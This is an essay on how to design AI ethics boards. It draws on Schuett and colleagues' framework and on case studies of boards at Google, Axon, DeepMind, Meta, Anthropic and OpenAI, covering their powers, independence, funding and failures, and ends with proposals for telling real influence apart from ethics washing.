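Customers learn as little from the announcement of an ethics board as from a signature on a vague code. They need to know whether the board would hear of the insurer's offer in time, and what would happen if it objected. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) groups the choices that determine this under five headings: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources.

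### What the board should do

A board could advise the company's directors on strategy, including research priorities and partnerships. This involves the board early, but directors who care mainly about profit can ignore its advice. The board could instead review each new model or research paper before release, one of the last chances to prevent harm. By then, though, the company has already spent money on the work and will be reluctant to stop.

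A board could also help assess the risks of particular systems. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may then take less care because they expect the board to catch their mistakes, even though a part-time board may only have time for a quick check. The board could also review the company's risk management in general, which is most useful where no internal audit team already does so, but few board members have the skills for it.

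The board could also interpret the company's principles. If the diagnostic company had promised to use its technology "for the benefit of patients", the board could rule on whether using it to set premiums counts. Such rulings make a vague code more specific, especially if the company publishes them. Finally, employees could take safety concerns to the board. They may trust it more than they trust their managers, and can discuss confidential material with it more safely than with a journalist. But a board that handles a case badly could expose the employee, so at least one member needs experience of protecting whistleblowers.

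Whatever jobs the company gives the board, it should list the events that require it to consult the board, such as a sale to a new kind of customer. If the board has no right to see specific matters, it will discuss whatever management brings to it, even if it is free to discuss anything.

### Inside the company or outside it

An internal board consists of employees. They know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can dissolve the board at will, and members may damage their careers by opposing a popular product.

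An external board is a separate legal body that has a contract with the company. It is more independent than an internal board, and the contract can make its decisions binding. It could also serve several companies and learn from each. But it takes longer to find out what is happening inside a company, and few companies want to give an outsider so much power.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, has the most elaborate external structure. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The separation is incomplete because Meta appointed the trustees, but Meta's managers cannot simply stop a member's pay.

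Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can break even a binding contract, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. The contract should therefore fix a penalty in advance and name someone with the right and the money to sue.

### Choosing the members

The first appointments matter most because a bad one can destroy the board. A separate committee can spend more time on them than busy directors would. The board is then more independent if it chooses its own new members, although it may end up choosing people who agree with each other. The company should be able to remove members for misconduct, but never for a decision they made on the board.

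Existing boards have had between eight and 22 members. Larger boards can take more cases and include more kinds of experience, while smaller ones reach agreement more easily but are more affected by one member's conflict of interest. Most boards need technical, legal and ethical expertise, and should also hear from people the technology affects. For the insurer's offer, that might mean someone whose illness would raise their premium. Senior members get management's attention more easily, which matters most on a board that can only advise, but they often have little time for the work.

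Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, paid members of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board held two formal meetings a year, so a member who attended both earned $15,000. Members of Meta's board work part-time and reportedly receive six-figure sums. More demanding work needs proper pay, but a well-paid member has more to lose by annoying whoever renews the appointment.

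### Votes, money and information

Voting rules can decide the result. Suppose a board of ten needs seven votes to act. Any four members can then ensure that a launch goes ahead if the board must vote to stop it, or block the launch if the board must vote to approve it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold makes a board likely to do nothing, so the charter should specify what happens in that case. The board must also be able to call its own emergency meetings.

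A company that funds its ethics board directly can use that funding to put pressure on the board. Meta reduces this problem by funding its board several years ahead. The board's annual budget is about $20 million. Donors could also fund a board.

The board also needs information that management has not selected. A manager can leave out a bad test result, send it late or bury it in a 300-page document. Board members can compare management's account with internal audit reports and conversations with staff, and pay an outside specialist when they lack the expertise. Whistleblowers may overstate problems, so the board should check their reports too.

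### Powers that decide a dispute

An ethics board's design matters mainly when the board and management disagree. The outcome then depends largely on four powers. The table gives a possible clause for each.

| Power | Clause in the charter | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| To see plans early | The company consults the board before it signs a contract with a new kind of customer | The board learns of the plan from a press release |
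| To publish | The board may publish its advice after 30 days, leaving out only trade secrets and personal data | The company ignores the advice and nobody knows |
| To delay or veto | After an objection the company waits 60 days, and only its directors can override the board, with published reasons | The product is on sale before the board has finished discussing it |
| To survive a dispute | The company pays three years ahead and cannot dissolve the board or dismiss members over a decision | The company replaces the board after its first refusal |

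These powers depend on each other. A veto is useless if the board hears of a product only after its launch. A board without a veto can still embarrass the company if it can publish. Members of a board that can neither veto nor publish can threaten to resign, but they can carry it out only once.

At Stanford University, researchers who apply for certain AI grants don't receive the funds until they have responded to a panel's questions about possible harm to society. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project. They were judging their own work, and some may have exaggerated to please the panel. But a project is easier to change before it has begun, so early advice doesn't need much enforcement.

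### Three boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people, who were to meet four times a year to discuss the company's use of AI. The council could publish a summary of its discussions, but had no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google cancelled the council in early April, before it met.

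The council failed over its membership before it had a chance to disagree with Google about technology. A more careful selection process might have prevented this. Google could abolish the council easily because the council was not a separate legal entity.

Axon's board had more influence at first. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited trial of drones that carried Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for Taser drones in schools. He had not consulted the board about this much larger scheme.

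Nine members resigned, among them Miles Brundage, who later co-founded AVERI. Axon paused the project. The resignations may have persuaded it to do so when the vote had not, but they also effectively ended the board. Axon replaced it with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025 the company began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. It no longer had to consult the board, which might have changed its mind because the technology had improved.

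In 2016, Google's DeepMind invited a panel of unpaid public figures to act as independent reviewers of its health work, which included Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with possible kidney injury. The reviewers could examine the work, commission outside studies with DeepMind's money and publish an annual report, but they could not stop a project. In their second report, in June 2018, they warned that DeepMind might gain too much power over health services, and asked it to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and Google wound up the panel, saying that it had suited a British project but not a global one.

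A reorganisation is a plausible reason for the panel's end, and there is no evidence that its critical report was the cause. But the reviewers lost their role just as their question about DeepMind's ties to Google became most urgent. A charter should therefore specify what happens to the board if the company is sold or merged. The simplest rule is that the new owner must keep the board for a fixed period.

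### A police committee that publishes its papers

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, and the local police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. The committee examines projects from the force's data scientists, often at the planning stage. It can advise the force to go ahead, change the project, provide more information or stop. The force makes the decision, but the committee's papers and minutes are public.

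Publishing the committee's papers has proved useful. In 2020 *Wired* used them to report a coding error in a system for predicting who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. Its developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%. After they corrected the error, accuracy fell below 20%, and they abandoned that version. The developers found the error themselves, but without the committee's papers the public would probably not have heard about it.

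Little research has examined how far the force follows the committee's advice. Marion Oswald, who had chaired the committee, published a study of it with colleagues in 2024. They found that people involved valued the committee's questions, but they recommended better feedback on what happened to projects after the committee had given advice. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the force followed that advice. The force could provide one by recording in the minutes, a year after each piece of advice, what it had done.

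### Binding on a post, advisory on the rules

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must answer these recommendations in public, normally within 60 days, but may refuse them.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but it can only recommend suspending an account. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered it newsworthy. In June the board ordered Meta to take the video down, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which would have hurt him much more in an election year, but Meta declined.

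By the board's own count, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations by late 2025. The board separates the recommendations that Meta has published information to show it carried out from those that Meta only says it carried out. Other boards could easily copy this practice.

Although the board is independent, it has not always received good information. In 2021 it said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that treated prominent users' posts more leniently. The company had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and the board learned more after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about it. The board also does not necessarily see large changes in advance. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and three months later the board criticised it for acting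 "hastily".

The board has survived these disputes, which might have ended Google's council or Axon's board. Its money was already in the trust, and closing it would have brought Meta bad publicity. But its binding power covers individual posts, which matter little to Meta's business. A developer that gave a board the same power over model releases would give up far more.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors

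Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who own no shares in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

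The Trust differs from a usual ethics board because it does not normally review individual decisions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they could advise the company to hold it back, press the directors they had elected to act, or replace those directors. Replacing directors is a slow remedy when a launch is a few days away, but the threat of it might work sooner.

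It is also unclear whether the directors would make such a decision. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule that leaves it to the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee of the kind the September accord calls for. Its two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

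The Trust can also block important decisions directly, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found a narrower right in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors, and the reported blocking power may be no more than this.

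A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The article describes this as a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes that passage and questions how much power the trustees have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

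A failsafe is reasonable, because trustees can also be wrong, and nobody outside the Trust elects them. But outsiders need its exact terms to judge how easily someone could use it, and as of early October 2026 the trust agreement was not public.

The trustees have used their power to appoint directors, choosing Narasimhan in April 2026, for example. There seems to be no public report of them removing a director or blocking a decision. One of their four directors resigned in May, and they had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. So for at least four months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

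The trustees' independence is also open to question. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But other trustees now know such a move is possible, and a cooling-off period of a year or two would remove the temptation. Mowshowitz also objects that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security institute, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They could judge whether the directors were doing their job, but would probably need outside help to judge a disputed safety test.

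### OpenAI's committee and the power to halt a release

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A later review found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Even so, the directors' legal right to dismiss him had made little difference. Besides legal power, a board needs support from people the company can't easily replace, and it is more likely to get that support if it can explain its decisions.

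OpenAI has since reorganised. A non-profit foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety. Stokel-Walker reports that under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. This power is more direct than any that Anthropic's Trust is known to have. OpenAI also cannot abolish it as casually as Google cancelled its council, because it made the commitment to a public official.

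Normally, however, an internal group assesses each model, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The launch then goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee can do that only if it learns of a problem in time, and much of what it learns comes from the company.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is also a director only of the foundation, but he attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

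The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever halted a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to say because the committee's proceedings are confidential. The committee may have had no reason to intervene, got its way in private, or failed to act when it should have. If OpenAI delays a model, outsiders can't tell whether the committee was involved. The committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and changed each year without revealing anything about the models.

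In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they appealed to the committee and two other bodies, writing that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The three denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is only their account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But the committee depends on employees to tell it what managers leave out, so it has a strong interest in finding out what happened. To do so, it would need its own access to records and staff.

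### Ethics washing, and how to tell

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing, the counterpart of audit washing, when it uses an ethics board or code to look responsible or to head off regulation without changing what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about a group he belonged to, which drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He said that industry representatives had outnumbered the ethicists, and that the group had dropped its proposed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

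The history of advisory boards partly supports the critics. Google, Axon and DeepMind all got favourable attention for inviting outsiders, and all could end the arrangement whenever they chose. A respected member also lends a company credibility whether or not the company listens. Christiano (2026) tried to prevent this in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

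Defenders reply that good advice often goes unnoticed. If a board persuades engineers to remove a feature before launch, there is no scandal and usually no announcement, whereas a mass resignation is widely reported. Public cases would therefore make boards look less effective than they are. In 2018 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that the company had given up significant sales because of advice from its internal ethics committee. DeepMind has said that its review committee helped shape the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. The philosopher Elettra Bietti has argued against dismissing all ethical work inside companies as a sham.

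Microsoft's and DeepMind's examples come from the companies themselves, which had a reason to tell them. Axon's decision on face recognition is better evidence because the board published its advice and the company then publicly changed its plans. In most other cases, an observer couldn't tell whether a board was a sham or very persuasive, because either kind would rarely seem to disagree with its company.

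To tell them apart, the company and the board would need to keep a register as they go along. For each proposal, management would enter its preferred plan, with a date, before seeing the board's advice. The board would then enter its advice, and management would add its response and what it finally built or sold. An outsider should be able to compare a sample of the entries with the company's design documents and emails. Most of the register could become public after a year or two, when fewer of the plans are still secret.

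The share of recommendations a company accepts is not enough to judge a board's influence. Suppose a board asks for 40 changes in a year and the company makes 36, or 90%. If the company had already planned or didn't mind making 35 of those, the board prevailed in only one of the five cases where the two sides disagreed. Meta's figure of about three quarters has the same weakness. The register would show which cases were disputed, because it would contain management's original plan.

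A company with many small projects could go further and send a random half of them to the board. Outside assessors would judge all the finished products without knowing which ones the board had seen. If the reviewed products were no better, the board has little effect on that kind of project. Rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a powerful model, should all go to the board, so this experiment wouldn't suit them. The best evidence of the board's influence on those decisions is what the company did on the few occasions when the board objected and listening would have lost the company money.
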